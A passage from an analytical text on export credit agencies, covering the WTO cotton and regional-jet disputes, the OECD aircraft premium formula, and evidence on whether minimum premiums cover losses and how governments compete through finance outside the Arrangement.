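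Finally, GSM 102 fees did not vary with the foreign borrower's creditworthiness. The CCC limited how much it would guarantee for each foreign bank, which reduced the possible loss but didn't make a weak bank pay more than a strong one. Considering all the evidence, the Appellate Body found it more likely than not that the programme ran at a loss, and it upheld the finding that GSM 102 was an export subsidy.

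The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *U.S. Opening Statement* at the appeal objected that item (j) does not require fees to rise with risk. That reading is correct, and a programme could charge everyone the same fee and break even by overcharging safe borrowers. But safe borrowers can usually find cheaper credit elsewhere, so the programme would probably end up with the risky ones. The Appellate Body therefore had reason to treat the fee structure as evidence of losses, although reliable accounts would have been stronger evidence.

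In another filing, USTR argued for reading item (j) in reverse, so that premiums high enough to cover long-term costs would prove that a programme wasn't a prohibited subsidy. That reading would give a well-priced ECA its own safe harbour, but it couldn't help the United States once the Appellate Body had found the premiums inadequate.

The case also shows how slowly the WTO works. On 1 August 2009, seven years after the complaint, arbitrators were still deciding how much Brazil could retaliate, as Davey and Sapir note. They ruled at the end of that month, and the two governments settled in 2014. An exporter that loses a turbine order to an underpriced guarantee gets nothing from a ruling like this. Enforcement has become harder since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals. A government that loses before a panel can now block the result by appealing,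 unless it has agreed to another appeals procedure.

### Why governments comply

Outside the EU, no one can quickly force a government to charge the minimum premium, but the evidence suggests that ECAs mostly charge it anyway. Ex-Im Bank's figures for 2003 show that nearly all the G7 agencies charged sovereign borrowers the minimum or slightly more, and UKEF now prices most of its longer-term business at the minimum. These are the agencies' own accounts, so they can't rule out hidden breaches.

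Part of the reason for high compliance may be that the rules are easy to follow. An ECA that wants to charge less can often do so within the rules by grading the buyer generously, giving the full discount for security or matching an outsider's offer. High compliance therefore doesn't prove that the floor has changed prices very much.

Repeated dealing gives governments another reason to comply. In the example above, a government that undercuts without being matched gains $3 million in that tender. If its rival finds out afterwards and both charge 4% from then on, each loses $1 million in every later tender. Ignoring interest, those losses cancel the gain after three tenders. Governments whose exporters regularly compete for power stations and railways will face each other in more than three. A government with one big exporter and few tenders ahead has less to lose, as does a minister who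 expects to leave office soon.

The notification and matching rules fit this explanation well, since they help governments discover cuts and respond to them. So do the events of 2023, when the Participants wanted cheaper cover for long loans and negotiated a common discount instead of undercutting each other. But this evidence is indirect, because confidentiality prevents outsiders from seeing whether retaliation, or the fear of it, has changed an ECA's price.

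Governments also share an interest in protecting their budgets. In its 2004 proposal, the European Commission wrote that the Arrangement "obviously exerts downward pressure on subsidies", though it gave no figures and was asking the Council to approve the text. This shared interest explains why governments would agree on a floor, but not why one of them would keep to it in a close tender, where the prisoner's dilemma applies. The agreement may still help finance ministries inside each government, because an official who wants to refuse a cheap guarantee can point to an international rule instead of arguing about the risk. This is plausible, but the Commission's claim doesn't show that it happens.

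The third explanation is fear of a WTO case. The panel in the cotton case noted that the Participants had developed the minimum premiums at least partly to comply with item (j), and the 2004 revision aimed to bring the text closer to WTO obligations. An ECA that charges the minimum could still lose a case, but the complainant could not use the comparison that hurt the United States. The threat also had some effect on American farm credits, as the first ruling led to higher fees and the end of two programmes.

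The same case suggests that WTO law isn't enough by itself. Ex-Im Bank and the CCC belonged to the same government, and item (j) applied to both. Only Ex-Im Bank's programmes were also subject to the OECD minimum premiums, and only its fees rose steeply with risk. The CCC kept its 1% cap even after losing. Farmers' political influence may also explain the difference, as may the fact that Congress had written the cap into law. But the difference is what we would expect if a specific minimum, watched by rival agencies, prevents underpricing better than a general duty to break even that a court might examine years later.

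## The separate premium rules for civil aircraft

Civil aircraft have their own minimum premiums under the Aircraft Sector Understanding, a separate agreement annexed to the Arrangement. Only a few governments have had an aircraft manufacturer to support. France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom back Airbus, and the United States backs Boeing, while Brazil's Embraer and Canada's Bombardier long competed in smaller regional jets. Each government treated its manufacturer as a strategic asset, much as some now treat their AI developers, and could use cheap credit to win it orders. Brazil joined the others in agreeing to common minimum premiums in 2007, after it and Canada had spent years challenging each other's financing at the WTO.

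### Brazil and Canada at the WTO

The OECD countries agreed on special terms for aircraft in 1986, but Brazil was not a party to them. According to the WTO's *Brazil* (1999), the appeal ruling on Canada's complaint, Brazil's PROEX programme subsidised Embraer's sales to foreign airlines. PROEX paid part of the interest on the buyer's loan, at first 3.8 percentage points a year. On a $10 million loan repaid in 30 equal half-yearly instalments, that comes to about $2.9 million before discounting. Flight International reported that Bombardier claimed PROEX lowered Embraer's prices by $2.5 million to $4.5 million and was largely responsible for half of Embraer's orders.

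Brazil brought its own complaint against Canadian support for Bombardier, including a federal fund called Technology Partnerships Canada. Both governments lost on appeal in August 1999. Brazil then lowered its interest payments to 2.5 points, but a second ruling found it still in breach.

Canada asked to retaliate by C$700 million a year, but the arbitrators in the WTO's *Brazil* (2000) allowed C$344.2 million. They estimated that Embraer would deliver 1,118 jets between 2000 and 2005, with subsidies worth $1.4 billion in present value, and divided the total by six to get the annual amount. The subsidy averages about $1.25 million per jet, half of Bombardier's lowest figure. Much of the gap may arise because the arbitrators discounted future payments, subtracted the banks' fees and assumed that many of the jets would receive only 2.5 points.

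Brazil then announced that it had revised PROEX and removed the prohibited subsidy, according to the case summary *Brazil*. In July 2001 a panel accepted the new version because Brazil could run it without breaking WTO law. The safest way to do that was to follow the OECD's minimum interest rates, which Brazil had no part in setting.

Meanwhile, Canada had started to match Embraer's offers. In 2001 its ECA, Export Development Canada, offered below-market loans to Air Wisconsin, an American airline that was buying up to 75 Bombardier jets. *Canada* (2015), a published comment on the case, describes Brazil's challenge to this deal and others that federal and Quebec agencies had supported. Brazil won again and asked for the right to impose $3.36 billion in retaliatory measures.

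The arbitrator in the WTO's *Canada* (2003) valued the Air Wisconsin subsidy at about $3.28 million per jet, or 15% of the price. That price came from a Bombardier press release and was probably too high, but Canada would disclose the actual price to the arbitrator only if Brazil could not see it. The arbitrator refused those terms and used the published figure. The total was $206.5 million for the 63 jets still undelivered when the deadline for withdrawing the subsidy passed.

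Canada argued that the arbitrator should halve this amount because it had only been responding to a cheap offer from Embraer. The arbitrator rejected this and wrote that Canada "should not take the law into its own hands". An earlier panel had said that matching was not one of the Arrangement's interest rate provisions, so the WTO safe harbour didn't cover it.

Canada also said it would honour its contract with Air Wisconsin, which meant continuing the subsidy. Research Money's *WTO rules against Canada in aircraft dispute* reported that Brazil won the right to C$385 million (about US$248 million) in retaliation. The arbitrator set this amount a fifth higher than the subsidy to encourage Canada to comply.

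Neither government used its right to retaliate. Trade sanctions would have raised prices for each country's own importers, and the threat did little to stop the subsidies. *Regional Jet Trade Wars* (Sullivan, 2015), written while the disputes were still running, found that countermeasures had so far failed to secure compliance. Brazil did change PROEX after the WTO authorised Canada's sanctions, but Canada kept financing the Air Wisconsin jets.

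### From litigation to a common floor

In July 2007, Brazil and the Participants to the Arrangement signed a new Aircraft Sector Understanding in Rio de Janeiro. The WTO cases probably led to the agreement, although this isn't stated in the OECD's history of the rules. One of its aims was to exchange information and resolve disputes over export credits early. An explicit aim of the 2011 revision was to avoid litigation elsewhere.

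Both governments had learned from the cases how little they could gain from suing. The award against Canada excluded jets delivered before the deadline, so a government could keep the benefit of any subsidised sale it completed quickly. Even when the WTO authorised retaliation, the amount was close to the subsidy, which is a weak deterrent for a government that values an order at several times the cost of winning it.

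Brazil had a further reason to join: membership gave it a say in the interest rate rules, which its competitors wrote and which it had to follow if it wanted the WTO safe harbour. It joined only the aircraft rules, so it did not have to accept limits on its other exports. Canada and the others gained a commitment from the one major exporter outside their agreement.

The aircraft agreement has eleven members, whom the OECD text also calls Participants. They are the members of the main Arrangement, with Brazil in place of Türkiye. Since 2007 the agreement has not relied on the Arrangement's general provisions.

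### How the 2011 rules grade airlines

The current version of these rules took effect on 1 February 2011. Under Annex III of the OECD text, the Participants keep a common list that places each airline in one of eight risk categories based on its unsecured credit rating. Every ECA must use the category on the list, whereas under the general rules each ECA classifies buyers itself.

An ECA that wants a different grade must send a request to the secretariat, which circulates it without naming the sender. The other Participants have ten working days to object. If one objects, experts have ten more days to agree, and then the Participants have five. If the disagreement continues, a Participant can turn to a credit rating agency, normally at the airline's expense. Until then, any existing grade stays in force.

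This removes the bias in the general rules, which let an ECA adopt a rival's more lenient grade when talks fail. In aircraft finance, an ECA that wants to grade an airline generously must first persuade its competitors or the rating agency. The procedure is practical because there are only a few hundred airlines, and the same ones buy repeatedly. But the list is confidential, so outsiders can check the minimum for each category but not whether an airline is in the right one.

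Airlines with weak credit must also give the lender extra protection. An airline rated B-, for example, needs three safeguards, at least two of them from a stricter group: a smaller loan, equal instalments of principal, or repayment within ten years. An ECA may replace one of these stricter safeguards with a 15% surcharge on the premium.

### How the aircraft minimum follows the market

The minimum has two parts, a base rate for the airline's category and a surcharge that depends on market prices:

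```
market surcharge = blend factor × (0.5 × market spread − base rate)
                   or zero, if this is negative

minimum premium  = base rate + market surcharge
```

The market spread is a 90-day average of what investors charge companies with the same rating, according to Moody's. The formula halves this spread because it is for unsecured debt, whereas an aircraft lender can seize the aircraft. The table shows the base rates before any reset.

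| Category | Airline's rating | Base rate, basis points a year | Base rate, % up front | Blend factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAA to BBB- | 89 | 4.98 | 0.70 |
| 2 | BB+ and BB | 98 | 5.49 | 0.65 |
| 3 | BB- | 116 | 6.52 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B+ | 133 | 7.49 | 0.45 |
| 5 | B | 151 | 8.53 | 0.40 |
| 6 | B- | 168 | 9.51 | 0.35 |
| 7 | CCC | 185 | 10.50 | 0.35 |
| 8 | CC to C | 194 | 11.03 | 0.35 |

An airline close to default pays a base rate only 2.2 times that of the strongest airline, partly because the aircraft and the extra safeguards protect the lender.

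The Participants reset the base rates every April, using a four-year average of what lenders lost on defaulted loans that had first claim on the borrower's assets. The rates in the table assume a loss of 19%. If the average recorded loss is 45% or more, the formula uses 25% instead, and the category 4 base rate rises from 133 to 175 basis points.

The surcharge changes every quarter. Suppose a B+ airline buys a $50 million jet with a $42.5 million loan, and unsecured investors charge 400 basis points for that rating.

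1. Half the market spread is 200 basis points.
2. The surcharge is 0.45 × (200 − 133), or about 30.
3. The minimum is 163 basis points a year.

Using the table's ratio between yearly and up-front rates, this is about 9.2% of the loan, or $3.9 million.

The same airline's minimum looks quite different when credit is cheaper or more expensive:

| Market spread | Half the market spread | Minimum premium | Minimum compared with half the spread |
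|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 133 | 33% higher |
| 400 | 200 | 163 | 18% lower |
| 800 | 400 | 253 | 37% lower |

If half the spread is a fair estimate of the private price, official cover costs more than the private price when private credit is cheap and less when private lenders are nervous. This effect is stronger because the market surcharge can't raise the minimum by more than 10% from one quarter to the next. If spreads doubled from 400 to 800, the minimum would take five quarterly resets to climb from 163 to 253. The minimum also can't exceed twice the base rate. These limits keep airlines' costs stable in a crisis, at some risk to the treasuries that provide the cover.

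Because the surcharge can't be negative, an ECA can't charge less than the base rate, even when investors become careless and accept less. The minimum actuarial premium has a similar effect for other exports to rich countries.

### The discount for enforceable repossession

An aircraft is good security only if the lender can get it back. The Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty, and its aircraft protocol created an international register of claims on aircraft and gave creditors standard rights to recover the aircraft. An ECA may take up to 10% off the minimum premium if the airline's country applies the treaty properly. For the $42.5 million loan above, the full discount is worth about $390,000.

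To qualify, a country must have ratified the treaty, made certain optional commitments and put them into national law. One such commitment is a deadline for a bankrupt airline to resume payments or return the aircraft. The Participants keep a list of countries that qualify. The aircraft itself must also be on the international register.

India had ratified the treaty but not fully written it into domestic law when the airline Go First entered bankruptcy in May 2023, and leasing companies waited about a year for a court to release their jets. The discount rewards governments for closing such gaps, since their airlines can then borrow more cheaply.

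But a treaty protects creditors only while the government respects it. Russia had joined the convention, yet in 2022 its airlines kept roughly 400 foreign-leased jets after sanctions required the owners to end the leases. A lender can't rely on an aircraft's resale value if it can't get the aircraft out of the country.

### The airlines that couldn't use export credits

The Airbus and Boeing governments also had an unwritten understanding known as the home-country rule. Their ECAs didn't finance sales of Airbus or Boeing jets to airlines based in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany or Spain, where each side would have resented subsidised credit most. The rule didn't cover regional jets, so Canada could finance them for Air Wisconsin.

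The rule suited the manufacturers better than the airlines in their home countries. Delta and Lufthansa had to borrow privately, while Emirates and Air India could buy the same aircraft with a government guarantee and compete with them on long-haul routes. If the premium was too low, the guarantee subsidised the foreign airline as well as the manufacturer. On the $42.5 million loan, undercharging by 50 basis points a year amounts to an up-front subsidy of about $1.2 million per jet.

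In November 2011, Delta and its allies sued Ex-Im Bank over $3.4 billion of guarantees for Air India's Boeing purchases. US law requires the bank to consider whether its support will harm American industries, and Delta argued that the bank's screening procedure effectively exempted aircraft. A federal judge ruled for the bank in 2012. In 2013 an appeals court ordered the bank to explain its procedure better but left the guarantees in place, and in 2015 the bank won again in a district court.

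The courts were reviewing the bank's procedures, so they didn't decide whether its premiums were too low. But Delta's economic argument was reasonable. A floor that treats Airbus and Boeing equally can still be below the market price, and taxpayers and unsupported airlines then bear the cost. The current OECD text reflects this concern, since one of its aims is to avoid distorting competition with other sources of finance.

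The lawsuit began nine months after the new minimums took effect, but transitional arrangements kept the old terms available for some earlier orders. The last of these arrangements ended only in December 2020, according to the OECD history.

### The decline of official aircraft finance after 2011

The 2011 rules raised premiums sharply. The initial minimums ranged from about 7.7% of the loan for the strongest airlines to 14.7% for the weakest. A strong airline had previously paid around 4%, and its increase was equivalent to roughly 0.65 percentage points a year.

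Official support then shrank. Export credits had financed about 30% of new airliner deliveries in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. By 2015 the share was well below 20%, and later in the decade it was around 5%. Higher premiums were one cause among several:

- Private finance became cheap and plentiful. Interest rates were low, and bond investors, banks and leasing companies competed to finance aircraft.
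- Ex-Im Bank's legal authority lapsed from July to December 2015. After that, its board had too few members to approve deals above $10 million until May 2019.
- In 2016 the British, French and German ECAs suspended support for Airbus, after the company reported errors in what it had told them about its use of sales agents.

The share was already falling in 2013 and 2014, so the American lapse can't explain the start of the decline. Official finance also didn't return to its earlier level after Ex-Im Bank regained its full powers in 2019. The interruptions in the United States and Europe probably deepened the fall, but airlines found other lenders and seem to have had little reason to come back.

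The effects of the premium increase and cheap private credit are much harder to separate, because each strengthened the other. Many airlines might have kept using guarantees if premiums had not risen, even with private lenders competing for their business. They might also have needed guarantees at the new premiums if private credit had stayed as scarce as in 2009. Under the current formula, official cover costs more than half the market spread when spreads are low, so the rules should cause its use to fall during a credit boom.

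The decline is good news if the aim was to stop governments from displacing private lenders. It is weaker evidence of whether governments would obey the floor under pressure, because they rarely had to refuse a deal that an airline couldn't finance elsewhere.

### Why governments could agree on aircraft

Because there were only a few producers, a small group of governments could cover nearly the whole market. Once Brazil joined, the group included every major exporter of large or regional jets. Each government knew its rivals and expected to compete with them again for the next order. Large aircraft orders are also public, so a suspiciously cheap financing package is easier to notice than one for an ordinary factory.

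The risk was easier to price for aircraft because a lender can move a repossessed jet to another country and lease it to a different airline, which it can't do with a power station. The base rates assume that lenders lose 19% to 25% of a defaulted loan, compared with 50% in the market benchmark model for other exports. A smaller loss leaves less room for governments to disagree about the right premium.

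Credit markets also provided a common reference, so the Participants could use Moody's spreads instead of negotiating each change. The price of an individual aircraft is harder to observe, as the Air Wisconsin case showed, but the premium formula requires only the size of the loan and a measure of its risk.

Even with these advantages, the agreement covers only export finance. Governments can still help a manufacturer design and launch a new jet, and Brazil and Canada returned to the WTO over this kind of support. According to Embraer, Canada and Bombardier announced more than C$350 million in new subsidies in February 2017, the day before Brazil requested formal consultations over Bombardier's C Series jet. Airbus took control of the programme in 2018, and Brazil dropped the case in 2021. The export credit rules did not apply to the dispute, although development money can lower an aircraft's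 price just as cheap credit lowers the cost of buying it.

### China as a new manufacturer

China makes passenger jets but isn't a party to the aircraft agreement. Its state-owned manufacturer, COMAC, has delivered the C919, a rival to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, mainly to Chinese airlines, and export credit rules don't apply to those domestic sales. COMAC's smaller C909 had reached airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam by 2025, so some competition abroad has begun.

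The OECD text allows a new producer to attend meetings as an observer for two years, renewable once, while it presents its own export credit system for review. If the producer then confirms that it will follow the rules, it becomes a Participant after 30 working days. Even before joining, it can ask for an airline's risk category, propose additions to the common list and see the exceptions the Participants have agreed.

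If China stays outside the rules and offers cheaper credit, the Participants may match it, as they may under the general rules. But the aircraft rules allow matching only against outsiders, so a Participant that undercuts another faces consultations rather than a matching offer. This protects the premium floor among Participants, but not when their manufacturers compete with China's COMAC.

China has less reason to join than Brazil had. Embraer was an established exporter with much to lose from a subsidy contest, while COMAC still has to persuade foreign airlines to try its aircraft. Cheap finance could help it overcome their doubts about maintenance, spare parts and resale. A C919 is also weaker security for a loan than an A320, because those doubts leave fewer airlines able to take over a repossessed one. A properly priced loan for a new type of jet should therefore cost more, at the stage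 when the manufacturer most wants to offer cheap finance.

Brazil, Canada and the EU would have a stronger legal remedy than the United States in a WTO complaint against Chinese aircraft credit. They and China have joined an alternative appeals arrangement, so none of them can block a ruling in a dispute with another. The United States, where Boeing is based, hasn't joined.

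## What the premium rules have achieved and where competition has moved

Higher premiums may have caused the fall in official aircraft finance after 2011, but private credit became cheap at the same time. The general premium rules are just as hard to assess. Success could mean that ECAs charge similar premiums for the same risk, that premiums cover losses, or that governments no longer use price to win orders. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others.

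### Did premiums converge?

The best evidence is still the Ex-Im Bank survey of the G7 agencies' business in 2003, four years after the minimums took effect. Premiums for governments clustered at the minimum, but the average surcharges added to it for companies and banks varied widely between agencies, from 5% to 121% in Mexico. If the sovereign minimum was 6%, cover for a $100 million loan to a Mexican company would have cost $6.3 million from the cheapest agency and $13.3 million from the most expensive.

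This contrast is useful because the same agencies priced both kinds of borrower in the same year. If they had come to agree about risk, their prices for companies should have converged too. One agency added about 120% for companies in both Mexico and Turkey, and another added about 50% in both, which suggests that the gap partly reflects each agency's fixed policy on companies, not just differences between buyers. But the agencies also shared a country grade, which made it easier to agree about governments than about companies. Without a matching survey from before 1999, we can't tell how far sovereign premiums moved to reach the minimum.

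In September 2011, minimum premiums for companies took effect and those for governments fell slightly, according to Ex-Im Bank (now EXIM). The new floor for companies should have narrowed the range of premiums, at least by raising the lowest ones. Later evidence is indirect, and some of it points to remaining gaps. In EXIM's mid-2026 *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition*, American exporters complain that the agency wants a finance ministry guarantee before it treats a loan as sovereign, while other agencies accept a tacit understanding that the government would rescue a state utility.

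On the earlier $100 million loan in a category 5 country, two ECAs that disagree about the tacit guarantee could apply the same formula and reach premiums that differ by $4.1 million.

### When the minimum becomes the price

One objection is that the floor has turned into a fixed price. UKEF charges the minimum on the vast majority of its longer-term business, and Ex-Im Bank's policy in 2003 was to charge it on loans to governments. ECAs that all use the same table no longer test each other's judgement. Two category 4 governments with expected losses of 4% and 8% would both pay 6.40% on the standard loan, and the agencies would have little reason to correct the table.

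Clustering at the minimum premium is consistent with convergence, one of the two Knaepen principles, because the rules were meant to produce a common price. An ECA that charged less than its rivals for the same cover would defeat that principle. But the other principle requires the price to cover losses, so clustering is desirable only if the minimum is high enough to do that.

The floor's effect also depends on what an ECA would charge without it. The floor protects the treasury if the ECA would otherwise charge less, but if the ECA thinks the risk warrants a higher premium, the floor may do harm by giving it a respectable reason to undercharge.

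UKEF seems to be in the first position. It can't price below its own estimate of the risk, so when it charges the minimum, that estimate must be at or below the minimum. For most of its deals, the floor therefore either raises the price or makes no difference. This doesn't show what happens at an agency that can price below its own estimate.

### Did premiums cover losses?

The OECD collects data on ECAs' cash flow partly to check whether premiums are adequate. Between 1999 and 2022, its members' agencies took in 118.2 billion special drawing rights (SDR) more than they paid out, and their combined net cash flow was positive in every year (OECD, 2024).

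| Agency | Net cash flow 1999–2022, SDR billion | Of which 2005 and 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 22.4 | 6.8 |
| Germany | 17.9 | 9.5 |
| Italy | 16.5 | 6.8 |
| United Kingdom | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| United States | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Czech insurer, EGAP | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| All reporting agencies | 118.2 | 35.8 |

These figures combine short and long credits, but the minimum premiums apply only to credits of two years or more. The recorded surplus for longer credits alone is SDR 80.4 billion. That total is incomplete, because Germany doesn't report longer credits separately and the United Kingdom did so only for 1999.

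Much of the surplus has little to do with premiums charged under the rules, so it is weaker evidence that premiums cover losses than it appears. Two of the 24 years, 2005 and 2006, account for 30% of it. Russia and several other governments repaid old debts to the Paris Club early in those years, which probably explains most of the spike. Many of those debts came from loans that ECAs had covered long before 1999. The agencies also had a combined surplus of SDR 2.2 billion in 1999, when the minimums had been in force for only nine months.

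The recorded surplus on longer credits still averages about SDR 2.6 billion a year when 2005 and 2006 are left out, which supports the business lobby's claim that ECAs have collected more than they paid out since 2009. But cash flow makes a growing agency look financially healthier than it is. Premiums usually arrive years before claims, so an ECA could underprice its cover on every new loan and still report a surplus for years, as long as it kept selling more cover.

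Some agencies also did badly, which the total doesn't show. EGAP paid out more than it received in every year from 2014 to 2022. Norway's guarantee agency had a net outflow of SDR 695 million in 2020 alone. Both agencies were subject to the minimum premium rules, so the rules don't protect an agency from a run of bad years or from too much exposure to one industry.

Unlike long-run cash flow, which measures past results, UKEF's main test compares premiums with possible future losses. The Treasury requires UKEF to show each month that its premiums for the year will be at least 1.35 times an agreed level of possible losses. If that level is £100 million, UKEF must charge at least £135 million. A second test covers three overlapping three-year periods and requires premiums to exceed administration costs plus possible losses.

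UKEF meets these targets while pricing most of its longer-term deals at the minimum, so the minimum very likely gives it a reasonable margin over its own loss estimates. This is probably the best evidence that the floor is high enough, at least for the borrowers UKEF covers. But those estimates come from UKEF's model, and if the model underestimates defaults, UKEF can pass both tests every month and still lose money later.

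Low default rates are weaker evidence that premiums are right. EXIM, the American agency, reported a default rate of 1.023% on a portfolio of $34.8 billion at the end of September 2025. US law generally stops its portfolio from growing if the rate passes 2%, so it has a strong reason to turn down risky loans. A cautious agency can have few defaults even if its premiums are wrong.

Claims are also rising across the industry. Members of the Berne Union, the association of export credit and investment insurers, paid $11.1 billion in claims in 2025, up 17% in a year, according to its *Export Credit & Investment insurance*. That figure includes private insurers and short-term trade, so it can't show whether the minimum premiums are adequate.

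ECAs as a group have probably covered their losses since 1999. The minimums probably helped, especially where an agency would otherwise have charged less. But the OECD series starts in the year the minimums took effect, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Fewer sovereign defaults, recoveries on old loans and more careful lending could each have produced a surplus without the minimums.

### Did governments stop competing on price?

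US law requires EXIM to report cases in which foreign governments appear to break the Arrangement or exploit its loopholes. For 2025, EXIM had heard anecdotes but received no specific cases. This is mildly reassuring, but a rival's premium is normally confidential, so undercutting could escape notice.

EXIM sent its annual survey to 112 exporters, lenders and others, and 58 replied. Of these, 62% called it less competitive than other ECAs. They objected to its rules on American content, its paperwork, its caution about risk and a requirement to ship many goods on American vessels. High premiums weren't among the main complaints. The sample is small and consists of EXIM's recent users, so it misses exporters who gave up because of the price. Still, if rivals were regularly undercutting EXIM's premiums, its customers would probably mention it.

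So governments seem mostly to have stopped undercutting each other's premiums on ordinary export loans, but they still use finance to win business. The table shows the medium- and long-term support that EXIM tracks, in billions of dollars.

| Type of support | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export credits under the Arrangement | 66.9 | 55.8 | 98.5 |
| Other export credits | 49.0 | 15.3 | 24.1 |
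| Investment support | 92.2 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| Untied support | 19.5 | 17.6 | 17.0 |
| Market windows | 0.3 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Total | 227.9 | 154.2 | 197.2 |
| Share under the Arrangement | 29% | 36% | 50% |

The Arrangement covered half of this support in 2025, up from less than a third in 2016. If governments were abandoning the rules, we'd expect that share to fall. But the 50% figure overstates the importance of the minimum premium.

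Italy's support under the Arrangement rose by $9.5 billion in 2025, mainly for cruise ships, and France's rose by $7.7 billion, largely for a nuclear project. Support from the other countries fell by about $3.4 billion in total. Ships have their own annex. When governments agreed on it in 2002, they left minimum premiums to later work, and the OECD's history of the rules records no later agreement on them. The share of official support that is subject to a minimum premium is therefore probably well below half.

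The total also leaves out defence exports and domestic loans to exporters. Longer-term domestic support reached $34.6 billion in 2025, and including it lowers the Arrangement's share to about 42%.

### Finance beyond the minimum premium

The Arrangement covers loans tied to a particular export. A government that wants more freedom can support something slightly different.

Untied support requires no domestic content, so the borrower can spend the money anywhere, though the government hopes its exporters will benefit. Italy's PUSH programme, for example, backed loans to foreign companies that might become customers of Italian suppliers. Because the loans weren't tied to Italian exports, the minimum premium didn't apply.

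The drawback of this freedom is that a borrower may use an Italian guarantee to buy German machines. Several ECAs therefore now offer "semi-tied" support, where the loan may still be technically untied but the ECA expects a benefit for its own economy, such as future orders. Italy has moved PUSH in this direction and paused cover for borrowers and industries that weren't producing Italian exports. Austria introduced a "shopping line", a single facility that a borrower can use for many purchases, and Germany, France and Belgium offer similar products. EXIM reports that the financial terms of these products usually follow either the Arrangement or the market. Buyers may therefore benefit more from the convenience than from a low premium.

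Investment support finances a company's operations abroad. Suppose a Japanese manufacturer builds a factory in Vietnam. A Japanese agency can lend to the local subsidiary, which then buys Japanese equipment. The equipment might be the same as in an ordinary export deal, but the premium rules don't apply because the loan supports an investment. Investment support is the largest category outside the Arrangement, at $52.5 billion in 2025.

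In a market window, an ECA claims to act like a commercial lender and takes its price from the private market. The rules don't apply because the ECA supposedly gives no special benefit. Because private benchmarks for the same loan can differ widely, an agency free to choose among them can pick the lowest and call it commercial. But the amounts are small, and EXIM says that Belgium, now apparently the main provider, puts little pressure on competitors.

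Domestic support helps exporters at an earlier stage. The British Export Development Guarantee covers part of a bank facility that an exporter can use to build capacity. Italy provided the most longer-term domestic support in 2025, at $14.9 billion. The United States has also added finance for imports. In January 2025, EXIM's board created a programme to secure critical minerals and reduce reliance on China, according to *Considerations for EXIM's Reauthorization* (2026), a report by the agency's inspector general.

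Governments also compete through domestic content rules. The American agency treats US content as a proxy for American jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank*. Under its standard policy, it won't finance more than the American share of a contract. If 60% of a $100 million project is American, it can support at most $60 million. A rival agency with looser content rules could support the full $85 million that the Arrangement allows. Both could charge the same premium rate, but the buyer backed by the American agency would have to raise another $25 million elsewhere.

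Other changes have made loans larger or longer within the rules themselves:

- The Participants raised the limit on support for local costs from 15% of the export contract to 30% from 2008, and to 50% in most countries in 2021. A $100 million contract in a poorer country can now attract up to $135 million of official support.
- From 2021, a common line cut the down payment on eligible deals from 15% to 5%. The Participants later extended it, and TXF's *OECD officially extends 95% export finance coverage* (2023) called this a boon for export finance but not for private insurers.
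- The 2023 reforms allowed longer repayment terms.

The premium rules didn't necessarily cause any of this. EXIM's series starts in 2016, after the main rule changes of 1999 and 2011, and both untied and investment support have fallen since 2016. Governments also have other motives. EXIM attributes the growth in domestic support to mandates to rebuild domestic industry and secure supplies.

The evidence of displacement is clearer in foreign aid. The 1991 Helsinki rules banned tied aid for commercially viable projects. Tied aid of the kind they regulate fell from $9.6 billion in 1992 to an average of $4.1 billion a year between 1993 and 2007. EXIM says the minimum subsidy required for tied aid has also helped push governments to untie their aid. Trade-related untied aid reached $12 billion in 2025, about twice as much as tied aid. A rule on one form of support can therefore move government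 money into another, though untied aid is less likely to distort competition between exporters.

### China outside the Arrangement

China's two main agencies are China Eximbank, which lends to foreign buyers, and Sinosure, which insures exports and loans. EXIM estimates that they provided about $23.5 billion of medium and long-term export support in 2025, second only to Italy. They also provided about 45% of all investment support, or roughly $24 billion. China's total was around $47 billion, nearly a quarter of the support EXIM tracks.

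EXIM estimates these figures from news reports, databases and other public sources because neither Chinese agency answered its request for data. It excludes loans cheap enough to count as aid and subtracts an estimate of the Eximbank loans that Sinosure also insures. The total could be too high or too low, but secret loans are an obvious reason it might be too low.

The terms are harder to establish than the amounts, partly because China Eximbank's loans to governments have confidentiality clauses. Kenya's railway from Mombasa to Nairobi is better documented than most projects. In 2014 China Eximbank agreed to lend about $1.6 billion at 2% over 20 years and a similar amount at 3.6 percentage points above a floating market rate over 15 years. The first loan was heavily subsidised, but the second wasn't especially cheap. A package like this can win a contract even if one of its loans looks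 commercial, so a rival that sees only that loan would misjudge the offer.

Chinese export support has also fallen from a peak of about $39 billion in 2018. Regulators had imposed stricter risk controls on the policy banks and ECAs in 2017, after a series of project failures and defaults. This suggests that a lender outside the Arrangement can become more cautious after losses, though only once it has made the bad loans.

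EXIM thinks state-owned companies and banks have taken over some of the agencies' role. In a limited set of high-technology deals, it found that the number involving Chinese state companies more than doubled around 2018 and 2019, as ECA activity fell. EXIM counted deals rather than their dollar value, and it included Huawei, which is private. The sample is reasonable evidence that Chinese finance has become more varied, but it doesn't show that the total amount of that finance has stayed the same.

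### The talks that tried to include China

In 2012 the United States and China agreed to start the International Working Group on Export Credits to write new rules for all the major providers. Brazil, India and Russia took part alongside the Arrangement's members. The group originally aimed to reach an agreement by 2014. It began with rules for particular industries, including ships and medical equipment, and later worked on general rules. In November 2020 the United States, the EU and several other members suspended the technical negotiations.

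The members that suspended the talks were frustrated by the lack of progress on basic issues, including how much governments would disclose and which kinds of finance the rules would cover. Coverage was especially difficult for China because its state banks combine export promotion, development lending and commercial loans. A rule limited to Eximbank and Sinosure would have left out much of this lending, but a broader one would have restricted a large part of China's overseas finance.

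The political scientist Kristen Hopewell puts more weight on power. In *Clash of Powers* (2020), she argues that China's rise has undermined the export credit rules, because China is now a dominant provider but resists limits that rich countries designed. China also claims a developing country's freedom to support its industries. On this account, the talks failed because the two sides disagreed about whether China should accept the same obligations as its rivals, which better drafting couldn't have resolved.

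China's incentives fit this explanation. It could already offer terms that the Participants had agreed not to offer first, without having to disclose them. Joining would have reduced the risk of a subsidy contest, but China was gaining orders under the existing system. The Participants could threaten to match its offers, but matching them would cost their own treasuries money.

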